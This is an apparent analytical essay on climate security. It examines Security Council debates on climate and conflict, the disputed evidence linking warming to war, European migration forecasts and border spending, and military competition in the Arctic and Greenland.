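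The four largest national emitters, China, the United States, India and Russia, all had seats on the Council that day and together produced more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Of the four, only the United States voted for the draft, which would have placed no requirements on American power stations or cars. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, called the text "a small, practical and necessary step".

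### The argument about responsibility

At the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to a draft resolution on climate change and international security. He opposed a "generic, automatic connection" between the two, which he thought would distract the Council from the real causes of wars, including military interventions by some of the draft's supporters. He doubted that peacekeepers could learn to judge the effects of climate change in a short course. He added that because the whole world feels those effects, the resolution would give governments a pretext to put almost any country they disliked on the Council's agenda.

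The draft gave little support to that last fear, because the report it requested covered only countries already on the Council's agenda. Nebenzia also claimed to be defending the 80 states that had not sponsored the draft, but three of them, France, Kenya and Viet Nam, had just voted for it.

India had a more serious argument. In 2007 its ambassador denied that climate change was a threat under Article 39 of the Charter, which the Council must invoke before it can impose sanctions or authorize force. He warned that treating an uncertain, distant danger as such a threat would in effect amend the Charter without the formal process. In 2021 a later ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, told the Council that developing countries had spent nearly three decades building a system in which everyone had a say and rich countries accepted more of the burden. He argued that if the Council took over, a few states,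 many of them the largest historical polluters, could decide without the rest. He thought the sponsors wanted to hide how little progress they had made under the climate convention.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against the "securitization of climate issues". He said the most important step was to cut emissions to net zero, which the draft resolution did not address, and that the resolution could give developed countries new excuses for breaking their promises. If those countries were serious, he suggested, the Council should set up a mechanism to monitor whether they kept their promises.

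This charge of redirection came from governments with their own reasons to make it. In Glasgow, India and China had insisted on weakening a pledge to phase out coal. Some of the sponsors, including every member of the European Union except France, had emission targets in law, so it is hard to believe that they wanted to use the Council to avoid their climate commitments. But the critics were right about money. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and had missed the deadline.

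Kenya shared much of the criticism, and its view is more credible because it voted for the draft. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, recalled that African countries had reluctantly accepted a compromise in Glasgow for the sake of consensus, as richer countries backed away from earlier commitments. Some of those richer countries were now the draft's strongest supporters, and he wondered what they could promise in New York that they could not promise a month earlier. If the Council was going to deal with wars that climate change had made worse, he wanted it to have the courage "to also deal with the major emitters".

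Members could also have voted on a resolution like the one Kimani wanted, but it would have faced at least as many vetoes. The sponsors probably left out emissions to make the draft acceptable to the permanent members and to reassure those who feared that the Council would take over climate policy, but Russia still vetoed it. Leaving out emissions also made the critics' case easier to argue, because a Council that discussed only the effects of climate change in Africa and the Middle East was asking nothing of the countries that had caused most of it.

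There is little sign that the Council's work detracted from efforts to cut emissions. The measures took few resources, and negotiations under the convention continued every year, producing the Paris Agreement in 2015, between the Council's first debate and the veto. A more plausible drawback is that the Council's work took up the time of diplomats from small countries, which have few people to send to either forum.

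### Does warming lead to war?

The Council deals with war, so supporters usually argued that warming makes war more likely. In 2011 Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Council that regional changes in climate had worsened competition for land and water, and that this competition was already a key factor in local conflicts in Darfur, Chad, the Central African Republic and northern Kenya. He added that as many as ten peacekeeping operations, at a cost of $35 billion, had gone to countries where natural resources played a key role in the fighting. This proves little about the climate, since natural resources include oil, diamonds and timber.

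Darfur, in western Sudan, had become the standard example. Rebels there took up arms in 2003, the government armed militias against them, and more than 200,000 people died. Michael Kevane and Leslie Gray examined the region's rainfall records in *Darfur: Rainfall and Conflict* (2008) and found that rainfall dropped around 1971 but showed no downward trend in the thirty years before the war. The earlier drying may well have left herders and farmers with less land to share, but it does not explain why war broke out in 2003. The government's decision to arm the militias probably explains much more of the killing.

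The argument over Syria followed a similar course. *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought* (Kelley et al., 2015) estimated that human influence on the climate had made a drought as severe as that of 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely. It connected the drought with crop failures and with the movement of as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of cities in the years before the 2011 uprising. *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited* (Selby et al., 2017) argued that the evidence that climate change had caused the drought was weak, that far fewer people had moved because of it, and that nobody had shown that these migrants played much part in starting the unrest. It gave more weight to the government's economic policies, including cuts to fuel subsidies.

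Single cases like these are hard to settle, because nobody can know what would have happened in Syria without the drought. For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues instead interviewed eleven experts at length, then brought them together for two days of discussion. The experts were political scientists, economists, geographers and environmental scientists who had often disagreed with one another in print. All of them accepted that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk over the past century that climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They judged poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more important.

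The experts expected the influence of climate to grow. On average, they put the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13 percent in a world 2 degrees Celsius warmer than before industrialisation, and at 26 percent in a world 4 degrees warmer. These estimates are eleven people's judgments about conditions nobody has observed. Still, the group included well-known sceptics, so its agreement that climate has some effect is worth taking seriously. The experts were least sure about how climate produces that effect, which is close to what Zhang told the Council in 2021.

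On this evidence, it is fair to call climate change a "threat multiplier", as long as the multiplier is small, but its effect on conflict is a rather weak argument for cutting emissions. To prevent wars in the next ten years, the Council would do better to help poor countries build working governments, because emission cuts would hardly change the temperature in that time. The islands' argument is much stronger, since the sea will cover their land whether or not anyone fights over it. But most of the Council's texts on climate concern conflict, and there is no fighting for peacekeepers to stop on an atoll that is slowly becoming uninhabitable.

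### What the missions gained

The veto did not undo the Council's existing work on climate change. A few days after the vote, Florian Krampe of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Cedric de Coning of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs wrote that the UN's work would continue to grow and that Russia had delayed a general resolution by only "another year or two" (Krampe and de Coning, 2021). The work has grown, and climate change now features in eleven UN missions, according to *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, 2026). But five years after the vote, there is still no general resolution.

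For a mission, this usually means a sentence or two in its mandate, a passage in the secretary-general's reports and, in some places, an adviser. Advisers are most clearly useful in disputes over grazing. In 2007 Ghana's ambassador described reports of Fulani herders, driven south by the spreading Sahara, who carried assault rifles to confront farmers. An adviser who can predict where drought will send the herds can warn mediators, who can help both sides agree on routes and wells before anyone is shot. All of this useful work is adaptation to the effects of climate change.

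It is also easy to lose, because the Council renews most mandates every year or so, and each renewal needs nine votes and no veto. When a mission closes, its mandate lapses, as happened in Mali in 2023 after the military government told the UN to leave.

### The American reversal

Since January 2025 the United States has been a bigger obstacle to Council action on climate change than Russia or China. Under Biden it had voted for the draft resolution. In a Council debate in 2025, according to the United Nations, the American representative said that the Trump administration wanted the UN to go "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security. The representative also said that one permanent member, plainly China, produced more than 26 percent of the world's greenhouse gases and undercut its competitors, a complaint that was partly about trade.

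China has meanwhile become easier to work with. Its representative told the same meeting that the Council could examine climate and security case by case in the conflicts already on its agenda. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026), a Dutch-backed network on climate and security, credits some of this change to African members, whose accounts of the risks in their own countries make it harder to dismiss the subject as a European project. The network advises Denmark, a Council member until the end of 2026, and other supporters to protect the existing expert group, the wording in current mandates, and the joint pledges by sympathetic members to keep raising the issue. Funding cuts also threaten the advisers.

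More than 80 countries now belong to an informal group of friends of climate security at the UN, and global emissions reached a new high in 2025, according to the Climate Security Mechanism (2026). Emissions are a poor measure of the Council's work, though, because the Council had never tried to reduce them.

The Pacific states had more success outside the Security Council. Vanuatu, one of the countries for which Papua New Guinea had spoken in 2007, led a campaign that persuaded the General Assembly in March 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on climate change. The court delivered its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025 (Security Council Report, *November 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The judges concluded unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state which breaches it may owe reparations.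 The opinion is not binding, but it is about emissions, and Vanuatu obtained it through the General Assembly, where, as the Group of 77 had insisted in 2007, every country has a vote.

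## European migration and border policy

The islanders who spoke in the Security Council feared losing their countries, while European governments worried more about where such people might go. In June 2007, two months after Britain's debate in New York, European Union leaders asked for a report on climate change and security from Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. They delivered *Climate change and international security* (High Representative and European Commission, 2008) the following March.

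Solana and the Commission called climate change a threat multiplier, a phrase CNA's retired generals had popularised a year earlier, and listed seven kinds of threat, with migration fourth. They cited a UN prediction of millions of environmental migrants by 2020 and warned that Europe "must expect substantially increased migratory pressure". They thought North Africa and the Sahel might lose three quarters of their rain-fed farmland to drought and overuse, and that more people from further south would travel through North Africa to Europe.

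Their proposals were much milder than that warning. The only one about migration policy was to "consider" this additional pressure when developing a common European approach. They also wanted EU analysts to watch for possible migration, along with border disputes and failing states. They did not ask for patrols, fences or more money for Frontex, the EU's border agency, which had operated since 2005. They wanted to build adaptation into the EU's aid programmes for vulnerable regions. They described investment in cutting emissions as part of "preventive security policy" and wanted the EU to use all its foreign relations to secure a global climate agreement by the end of 2009.

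Climate Diplomacy observed that the paper was not highly alarmist, which was true by the standards of the time. *Global Climate Wall* (Miller, Buxton and Akkerman, 2021), a report for the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and campaigning organisation in Amsterdam, collects more alarmist examples. Chris Parry, a British rear admiral, compared future migrants to the Goths and Vandals who brought down Rome. In 2007 a group of American foreign policy experts predicted that Europe would be unable to stop migration from North Africa "except by means approximating blockade".

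### Where the 200 million came from

Most of the very large forecasts go back to Norman Myers, an Oxford environmental scientist who had argued in 1989 that environmental damage was a security threat. In 1993 he predicted 150 million "environmental refugees" by 2050. He used population projections to loosely count the people whom rising seas might affect in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Egypt and China, then added 50 million for food shortages. He called the result rough. In 1995 he estimated that there were already 25 million such refugees and raised his forecast for 2050 to 200 million.

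The later figure spread widely, and the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, repeated it. In 2005 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) used another of Myers's numbers, warning that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, and published a map of the places they would leave. UNEP's warning gave one scientist's rough estimate the authority of the United Nations. Solana and the Commission did not say which UN forecast they were using, so it is unclear whether their "millions" also came from Myers.

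A critic said on BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2013) that Myers had taken a map of the world, worked out which areas would flood if the sea rose by, say, 50 centimetres, and assumed that everyone living there would have to migrate, many of them to rich countries. The critic thought Myers's motive was laudable but saw no basis for the calculation, which Myers defended on the same programme. Robert McLeman, a migration researcher, told the magazine Geographical that many of the projections were done on the back of an envelope, though he admitted that this was a slight exaggeration.

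The number of people exposed to rising seas is at best an upper limit on the number who will move, and a very poor guide to how many will reach another continent. Suppose ten million people live on a stretch of coast that will be below the high-tide line in 2050. Myers's method counts all of them as refugees. But the government may build dykes, and some families will raise their houses or plant other crops. Many of those who leave will go no further than the nearest city, and some people will be too poor to leave at all.

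Migration researchers have mostly abandoned the figure of 200 million climate migrants. Gemenne (2011), in *Why the numbers don’t add up*, reviewed the published estimates and predictions and the problems with their methods. Caroline Zickgraf, his colleague at the University of Liège, said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Thinking About Climate Migration All Wrong?* that academics never use some of the numbers she keeps hearing elsewhere, including the 200 million. The International Migration Institute's *Climate refugees* calls the threat of climate migration a fabrication.

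UNEP eventually took its map off its website, which, as Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* points out, only drew more attention to the story. The forecast was still used in some places after that. G4S, a security company that has worked for the American border agency, told an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures that the UN had projected 50 million environmental refugees, and that this might bring G4S business.

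### Where people go after a disaster

Researchers who reject Myers's arithmetic accept that floods and storms drive people from their homes. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which collects the standard data, counted 29.9 million movements caused by disasters in 2025 (*Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026*). This was 35 percent lower than in 2024, an exceptional year, but 13 percent above the average for the decade.

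The total counts movements, so a family of four that flees two storms in one year adds eight. Many of the moves are short. The total includes nearly 1.6 million evacuations after tsunami alerts in Chile and Japan, which were unrelated to climate and caused no lasting displacement. At the end of 2025, 13.6 million people were still living away from home because of disasters, including earthquakes. That is about a quarter of the environmental refugees Myers expected by 2010.

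Where the movements took place matters more for European policy. The Philippines alone accounted for 10.7 million of them, and East Asia and the Pacific as a whole for well over half. There were 294,000 in the Middle East and North Africa, the region whose migrants had most worried Solana and the Commission, and 2.9 million in sub-Saharan Africa.

IDMC counts only people who stay inside their own country, and nobody has a comparable count of those who cross a border. Displacement caused by slow changes such as failing harvests is also harder to record than displacement caused by a cyclone, and people who leave a farm after five bad years often describe themselves as looking for work. But researchers broadly agree that most people displaced by disasters remain in their own countries. Miller and his colleagues, who have good reason to stress the scale of climate migration, agree, though they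 expect the number who cross borders to grow.

### What the EU proposed after 2008

In December 2008, Solana, the EU High Representative, followed his paper with recommendations, *Climate Change and Security* (2008), in which he argued that climate change belonged in the mainstream of foreign and security policy. During the March summit, experts had told The Christian Science Monitor (*At E.U. summit, climate change billed as major security risk*) that Europe would have to develop a common immigration policy that accounted for environmental migration.

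The European Commission next treated the subject at length in a 2013 staff paper, *Climate change, environmental degradation, and migration*. It published the paper alongside the EU's strategy for adapting to climate change, and so grouped the subject with flood protection and drought relief instead of border control.

In 2015 more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe, most of them from Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq. That year the Commission set out a European Agenda on Security and a European Agenda on Migration. Miller and his colleagues describe how the security agenda tied security policy closely to the migration agenda. Negotiations over a common asylum system then took almost a decade. The resulting Pact on Migration and Asylum came into effect on 12 June 2026. Its ten linked policies include closer tracking of applications, stricter controls, faster deportation and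 a list of "safe" countries whose citizens are presumed not to need protection.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Climate Blind Spot in Europe’s New Migration Pact* (2026), Shana Tabak finds that the EU's pact gives climate change only a "fleeting nod" and contains no concrete measures to deal with its effects on migration. She thinks the policy is still a response to the migrant arrivals of 2015. Two parts of the pact could still be useful. The EU's early warning system for mass arrivals, which officials have used mainly for Ukrainians, could also cover floods and wildfires. Partnerships that bring skilled workers to Europe could supply the electricians and solar installers it needs to replace fossil fuels, which is the closest the pact comes to reducing emissions. Tabak wants the EU to link its migration policy to agreements that fund climate adaptation in the countries people leave.

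The legal position of those who do reach Europe has hardly changed. Amouri (2026) explains in *Environmental displacement* that EU policies on adaptation, migration and aid increasingly recognise that environmental damage forces people to move, but that EU law has no protection status for them. A refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution, and losing farmland to salt is not persecution. EU law also protects people who face certain other kinds of serious harm, but environmental damage alone is not enough. Courts may stop a deportation, case by case, if the person would face inhuman or degrading treatment at home. Myers had chosen the word "refugee", which in law carries a right to protection, but European officials took up his subject without giving anyone that right.

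The EU has continued to strengthen its borders. In her annual address in September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reported falling arrivals and announced a stronger Frontex and a new emergency law on migration (Voxeurop, *SOTEU 2026*, 2026). Plans for faster returns and stricter controls followed in October (Euronews, *Faster returns, stricter controls*, 2026).

### Border budgets and climate finance

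The best-known attempt to measure redirection in this field is TNI's. Miller and his colleagues started with the ten countries that have emitted the most greenhouse gases since 1850, then dropped China, Russia and Brazil because they could not find border budgets for them. The other seven account for 48 percent of historic emissions. The researchers compared each country's average annual spending on border and immigration enforcement from 2013 to 2018 with its climate finance, the money that rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt.

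They used two figures for climate finance, the amount governments reported and an estimate based on work by the charity Oxfam. The estimate discounts loans that poor countries must repay and projects that have little to do with the climate. Japan, for example, had reported more than $700 million for a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh as climate finance, on the grounds that it would be cleaner than another coal plant.

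| Country | Border and immigration enforcement | Climate finance, as reported | Climate finance, after discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $19.6 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Germany | $3.4 billion | $7.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Japan | $2.2 billion | $11.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Canada | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
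| France | $1.0 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Australia | $2.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $32.1 billion | $14.4 billion |

TNI's headline was that these seven countries spend 2.3 times as much on borders as on climate finance. That ratio depends on the discount applied to climate finance, since the two totals are almost equal on the governments' own figures. It also depends heavily on the United States, which accounts for 59 percent of the border spending. The other six spent $13.5 billion on borders and, even after the discount, $12.6 billion on climate finance. Germany and France, the only EU members in the group, spent more on climate finance than on borders with or without the discount. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a claim about Europe, although McLaren and Corry repeat it in their study as a finding about "the world's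 biggest emitters".

The border totals are also approximate. The British figure includes the office that handles visas, and the Japanese one includes the whole coast guard, which also patrols disputed islands. But Miller and his colleagues left out the American coast guard, most of the money that Europe pays other countries to stop migrants, and Frontex, which would have added $437 million a year.

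The choice of what to compare matters more than these details. Climate finance is money sent abroad, but rich countries spend most of their mitigation money at home. During those years, German electricity customers paid several times their country's border budget to support wind and solar power, and the table includes none of it. TNI's figures are relevant to the promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries, which rich governments were failing to keep, but they are little evidence of whether those governments neglected the cause of climate change in favour of border control.

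Nobody seems to have repeated the seven-country comparison for the 2020s, so newer figures are incomplete. Frontex's budget rose from €5.2 million in 2005 to €460 million in 2020, and the EU reserved €5.6 billion for the agency for 2021–2027, or about €800 million a year. Reported climate finance from all rich countries also grew, from $79.6 billion in 2019 to more than $100 billion in 2022, by the OECD's count.

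### Did climate forecasts drive border policy?

The magazine New Internationalist suggests that large forecasts of climate migration may have backfired because border budgets have grown in response. The Transnational Institute (TNI) estimates that these budgets grew by 29 percent across the seven countries between 2013 and 2018, but the claim that the forecasts caused this growth needs more evidence.

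The order of events is evidence against the claim that forecasts of climate refugees drove the militarisation of borders. American spending on borders and immigration nearly tripled between 2003 and 2021, but the rise began when the Department of Homeland Security was created after the September 2001 attacks. Frontex began work three years before Solana's paper, and most of its growth up to 2020 came after the arrivals of 2015. Many of those arriving were fleeing the Syrian war, and the evidence that drought helped to start that war is disputed. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy covers migration control but not climate change, which shows that a government can militarise a border without any forecast of climate refugees.

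It is hard to find a European border measure that officials defended mainly on climate grounds. The British government's 2015 security strategy comes fairly close. It predicted that extreme weather would make conflict and migration more likely, and called for a stronger "ability to control migration". McLaren and Corry, drawing on other scholars, write that a climate security "mantra" was part of the justification for the military presence in the Mediterranean, and that similar language supported measures in the English Channel. But the British ministers they quote on the Channel crossings in 2023 spoke about values, lifestyles and illegal entry. Some far-right parties in Europe make the climate argument directly, presenting closed borders as a way to protect the environment, which scholars call "ecobordering".

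The border industry has also linked climate change to border security. Cobham, a British company that sells surveillance equipment, told investors that changes to countries' resources and habitability "could increase the need for border surveillance". Such statements show that companies hoped to profit from climate migration, but they are poor evidence that governments bought the equipment because of it.

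Governments most likely wanted tighter borders anyway and used climate language when it suited them, much as the Pentagon attached the climate label to building work it had already planned. *The challenges of the increasing institutionalization of climate security*, a 2024 commentary by Hardt, Jayaram and colleagues, including McLaren, similarly warns of the risk that misuse of climate security "could lead to" militarised responses to migrants.

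The language can still do harm. A minister who wants a new fence benefits if voters already believe that 200 million people are on their way, even if he never mentions the climate. *Climate Migration Is about People, Not Numbers* argues, more subtly, that a focus on numbers limits the responses people can imagine. It doesn't always do so. In 2015 the American law professor Michael Gerrard used large numbers to argue for letting people in, proposing that each industrialised country admit displaced people in proportion to its historic emissions. TNI puts the United States' share at 30 million of every 100 million displaced people, and the EU's at 18 million.

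### What the warnings were meant to achieve

Many of the people who issued these warnings wanted lower emissions. The critic on the BBC programme called Myers's motive laudable. Oels found that the German and British governments used security studies to support their case in the climate negotiations, and Solana's paper fits this pattern. Germany held the EU presidency when Europe's leaders asked for the paper. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, made the same argument to the Security Council in February 2021, warning of "huddled masses" arriving at "our borders" if the world failed to act. Britain was due to host the Glasgow climate conference that November.

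There is little sign that the strategy brought extra emission cuts in Europe. The EU opened its carbon market in 2005, and a year before Solana delivered his paper, its leaders agreed to cut emissions by a fifth by 2020. Solana wanted an agreement by the end of 2009, but the Copenhagen conference that December ended without a binding treaty. Migration warnings may have helped to defend existing policies, but emissions data would not show this. Survey experiments have tested whether the warnings persuade the public.

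The argument also has a weakness that its advocates seem to have underestimated. Emission cuts are as slow a remedy for migration as for war. A voter who fears new arrivals next summer will find border patrols more convincing than wind farms, and parties that oppose immigration readily promise patrols. In April 2022, fourteen months after his speech to the Council, Johnson announced that Britain would fly some asylum seekers who had crossed the Channel to Rwanda. He presented the plan as a way to put people smugglers out of business.

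## The Arctic

In their 2008 paper, Solana and the Commission also warned that melting Arctic ice was opening new sea routes and giving access to oil and gas, and they mentioned the flag that Russian explorers had planted on the seabed at the North Pole the previous summer. Most of the dangers in the paper were losses, but Arctic warming also gives some governments things they want. A government that thinks in terms of national security may therefore compete for these gains instead of trying to stop the melting.

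### What the melting opens up

Arctic sea ice covers its largest area in March and its smallest in September. The September 2026 minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all fall in the last 20 years. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) reports that the typical minimum is 34 percent below the early 1980s average but shows no significant trend since 2007. Winter ice is still shrinking. The March 2026 maximum was 14.29 million square kilometres, a statistical tie for the lowest on record (CIRES, *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again*, 2026). *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea ice decline* (Chan et al., 2026) finds that an apparent slowdown in winter losses was temporary.

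The best-known gain is the Northern Sea Route, which runs for some 5,600 kilometres along Russia's coast. It can shorten a voyage to Asia by seven to ten days compared with the Suez Canal, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Northern Sea Route Cargo Volumes Fall for Second Straight Year* (2026). But few ships use it as a shortcut. *Main results of NSR transit navigation in 2025*, by the Norwegian Arctic logistics centre CHNL, counts 103 voyages that ran the whole length of the route without stopping at a port on it. More than 13,000 ships passed through the Suez Canal in 2024, even though attacks in the Red Sea reduced traffic that year. Open water on the Arctic route lasted no more than two weeks in 2025. Shipowners must also pay for icebreakers and extra insurance, there are few ports, and sanctions on Russia deter many foreign companies.

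Most traffic on the Northern Sea Route starts or ends in the Russian Arctic. Interfax's *Rosatom expects cargo traffic along Northern Sea Route to rise 14%* (2026) reports total cargo of 37.02 million tonnes in 2025, using figures from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that runs the route. Ships making the full passage carried only 3.2 million tonnes of this, well over half of it crude oil. CHNL describes the core of the traffic as year-round exports from Arctic oil and gas projects. Warming is therefore helping to open a route that serves mainly to bring more fossil fuel to market.

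The seabed was supposed to be an even bigger prize. In 2008 the US Geological Survey estimated that 13 percent of the world's undiscovered oil and 30 percent of its undiscovered gas lay north of the Arctic Circle, mostly offshore. That year Scott Borgerson, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in "Arctic Meltdown" that without American leadership there might be an armed rush for these resources. He was making the resource competition argument, in which warming makes new wealth accessible and governments fight over it.

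Five years later, in "The Coming Arctic Boom", Borgerson wrote that the Arctic countries had cooperated instead. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and sometimes further out, so most of the expected oil and gas already had an owner. Norway and Russia settled their long dispute over the Barents Sea by treaty in 2010. In 2018 the United States, Russia, China, the EU and six other parties agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years. Cost also discouraged a rush. Shell abandoned its drilling off Alaska in 2015 after spending about $7 billion. So far, Arctic oil has fit Deudney's 1990 argument that trade usually supplies resources more cheaply than conquest.

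### Russia's strategies

Russia has the longest Arctic coast and the most ambitious plans. In the policy that President Dmitry Medvedev approved in 2008, the first national interest was to use the region as a strategic resource base. The policy also called for a dedicated group of forces there. Over the following years Russia created a separate Arctic command around its Northern Fleet, reopened Soviet airfields and built new bases on islands such as Kotelny and Franz Josef Land. The next version, which Vladimir Putin signed in March 2020, listed sovereignty and territorial integrity first. The threats it listed included other countries' military build-up and their attempts to obstruct Russian business in the region.

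In a development strategy for the Arctic published in October 2020, Russian officials wrote that the region was warming at more than twice the world's average rate, which they thought brought both economic opportunities and risks. They wanted to adapt buildings and infrastructure to the warming. Their numerical targets for the region included producing 91 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year by 2035, about ten times the 2018 output, but no limit on greenhouse gases. Burning that much gas would release about 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than Spain emits, although some of it would replace coal.

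Russia is far behind these targets. It wanted to ship 80 million tonnes of cargo along the Northern Sea Route in 2024, but the total was nearly 37.8 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Northern Sea Route cargo set new record in 2024*. The total fell slightly in 2025. Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, expects it to grow by about 14 percent in 2026, to about 42 million. He is still planning for 100 to 150 million tonnes, as World Nuclear News' *Russia's icebreaker fleet set to grow* reports, and wants to expand the icebreaker fleet from 11 ships to between 15 and 17.

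### American strategies

The Pentagon's first Arctic strategy, in 2013, aimed for a stable region where countries worked together. It warned that if others thought the United States was militarising the Arctic, an arms race might follow and cooperation might break down. The 2019 version focused mainly on competition with China and Russia. China had declared itself a "near-Arctic state" the year before, despite lying some 1,500 kilometres from the Arctic Circle.

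The Biden administration brought climate change back in its national Arctic strategy of October 2022, whose four parts covered security, climate and the environment, economic development, and international cooperation. The climate part included efforts to cut emissions within the region, such as methane and soot, which darkens snow and speeds up melting. Two years later the Pentagon published its own Arctic strategy, which described how climate change was transforming the region and warned that the first nearly ice-free summer might come by 2030. It proposed better sensors and communications, closer work with allies, and more exercises. Its lines of effort did not include emission cuts, so the division of labour was the same as in the Pentagon's adaptation plans.

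The United States also built up its Arctic forces. In 2022 the Air Force finished basing 54 F-35 fighters near Fairbanks, and the Army formed an airborne division in Alaska for Arctic warfare. In July 2025 Congress gave the Coast Guard about $8.6 billion for icebreakers, the largest recent sum.

Trump signed that law, but his administration rejected climate policy. Its 2025 National Security Strategy, as quoted in Alice Hill's *The Climate Threat*, attacked "disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies". The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 leaves out climate change but still treats access to the Arctic as a priority. Hill, who worked on climate resilience in the Obama White House, takes warming seriously and wants the country to adapt to it. But her passage on the Arctic moves from melting ice to Russian bases, Chinese icebreakers and an American shortage of ships that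 "hampers its ability to compete". Someone who considers climate change a hoax could accept all of those points except the melting ice.

### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark. Trump first proposed buying it in 2019, and after returning to office he threatened several times to annex it. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, he called acquiring Greenland a matter of national security because the island lies between the United States, Russia and Europe, and argued that Denmark could not protect it. In January 2026 he threatened to impose tariffs on European allies until he got Greenland, and suggested that he might take the United States out of NATO.

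Later that month, in Davos, Trump ruled out force, then met Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, and withdrew the tariff threat. He said a deal could provide for his planned "Golden Dome" missile defence, give the United States critical minerals and block Russian and Chinese ambitions, as Radio Canada International's *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal* (2026) reports. Much of this was already possible. A 1951 agreement allowed the United States to build bases in Greenland, and it had about 50 there at the height of the Cold War, according to Fortune (2026). Today it has one, Pituffik Space Base in the northwest.

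The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a new agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. It lets the Americans expand Pituffik, open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and propose others, subject to consultation. Only NATO members may set up military installations. Trump said he had won "permanent control over security", but the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in November without opposition, and Denmark's followed on 19 November by 109 votes to 0, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). Only a diplomatic note to Washington was then needed for it to take effect. Jens-Frederik Nielsen, Greenland's prime minister, said after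 the signing that rebuilding his people's trust in the United States would take time, according to Xinhua's *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger* (2026).

The role of minerals is unclear, partly because Trump contradicted himself. On 21 January he told the Davos audience that minerals were not driving his interest in Greenland, then announced within hours that the plan included mineral rights (Northey 2026, *Trump*). Rutte said he and Trump had not discussed minerals. Greenland's government has controlled the island's minerals since 2009, according to DW, and the September agreement did not change that. The agreement does restrict some foreign investment in "particularly sensitive" sectors, which it defines to include resource extraction. Washington's clearest gain on minerals is therefore probably a way to keep Chinese companies out. Greenland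 had already proposed in October 2025 to screen foreign investment, including in raw materials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale*.

Melting ice matters less to mining in Greenland than people often assume, because most of the known deposits lie on land that is already free of ice. A longer shipping season would help a little, but mining companies are short of roads, ports, workers and assured buyers. Some of the demand for the minerals comes from efforts to cut emissions, since rare earths go into the magnets of wind turbines and electric cars as well as into missiles. S&P Global's *EU pledges support for Greenland's critical minerals sector* (2026) reports that the EU offered Greenland €200 million in September 2026 for several sectors, including critical minerals for European industry.

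Climate change hardly appears in the security arguments. Rutte came closest in a Davos interview, quoted in *Trump's NATO deal would mean US mining and missiles in Greenland*, when he said NATO had to spend more effort on the Arctic because "we know the sea lanes are opening up", which is an effect of warming. In the preamble to the September agreement, the three governments cite adversaries' growing military activity, the Golden Dome and Greenland's "pristine environment", but not the climate. Greenland's ice sheet holds enough water to raise the world's seas by about seven metres, so its melting is a far greater danger to Tuvalu than any Russian base in Greenland would be.

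Greenland's own leaders made a different choice in 2021, when they stopped issuing licences for oil exploration, partly for the sake of the climate.

### Would the build-up have happened anyway?

Great power rivalry explains most of the military presence in the Arctic. The region was already heavily militarized during the Cold War, when the ice was much thicker, because the shortest path for bombers and missiles between the Soviet Union and the United States runs over the pole. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Americans secretly tried to build missile silos under Greenland's ice at Camp Century. Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, bases much of its nuclear submarine fleet on the Kola Peninsula, where a warm current keeps the ports open all year.

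The timing of the military build-up also fits rivalry better than melting ice. Russia created its Arctic command in 2014, the year it seized Crimea, and NATO began to focus seriously on the Arctic after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which led Finland and Sweden to join the alliance. The summer minimum of Arctic sea ice has shown no significant trend since 2007. However, governments plan for the ice they expect, and Russia's new bases along the Northern Sea Route make more sense if officials think foreign ships will soon be able to reach a coast that ice used to block. Warming probably influenced where Russia built, and perhaps how much, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for the build-up.

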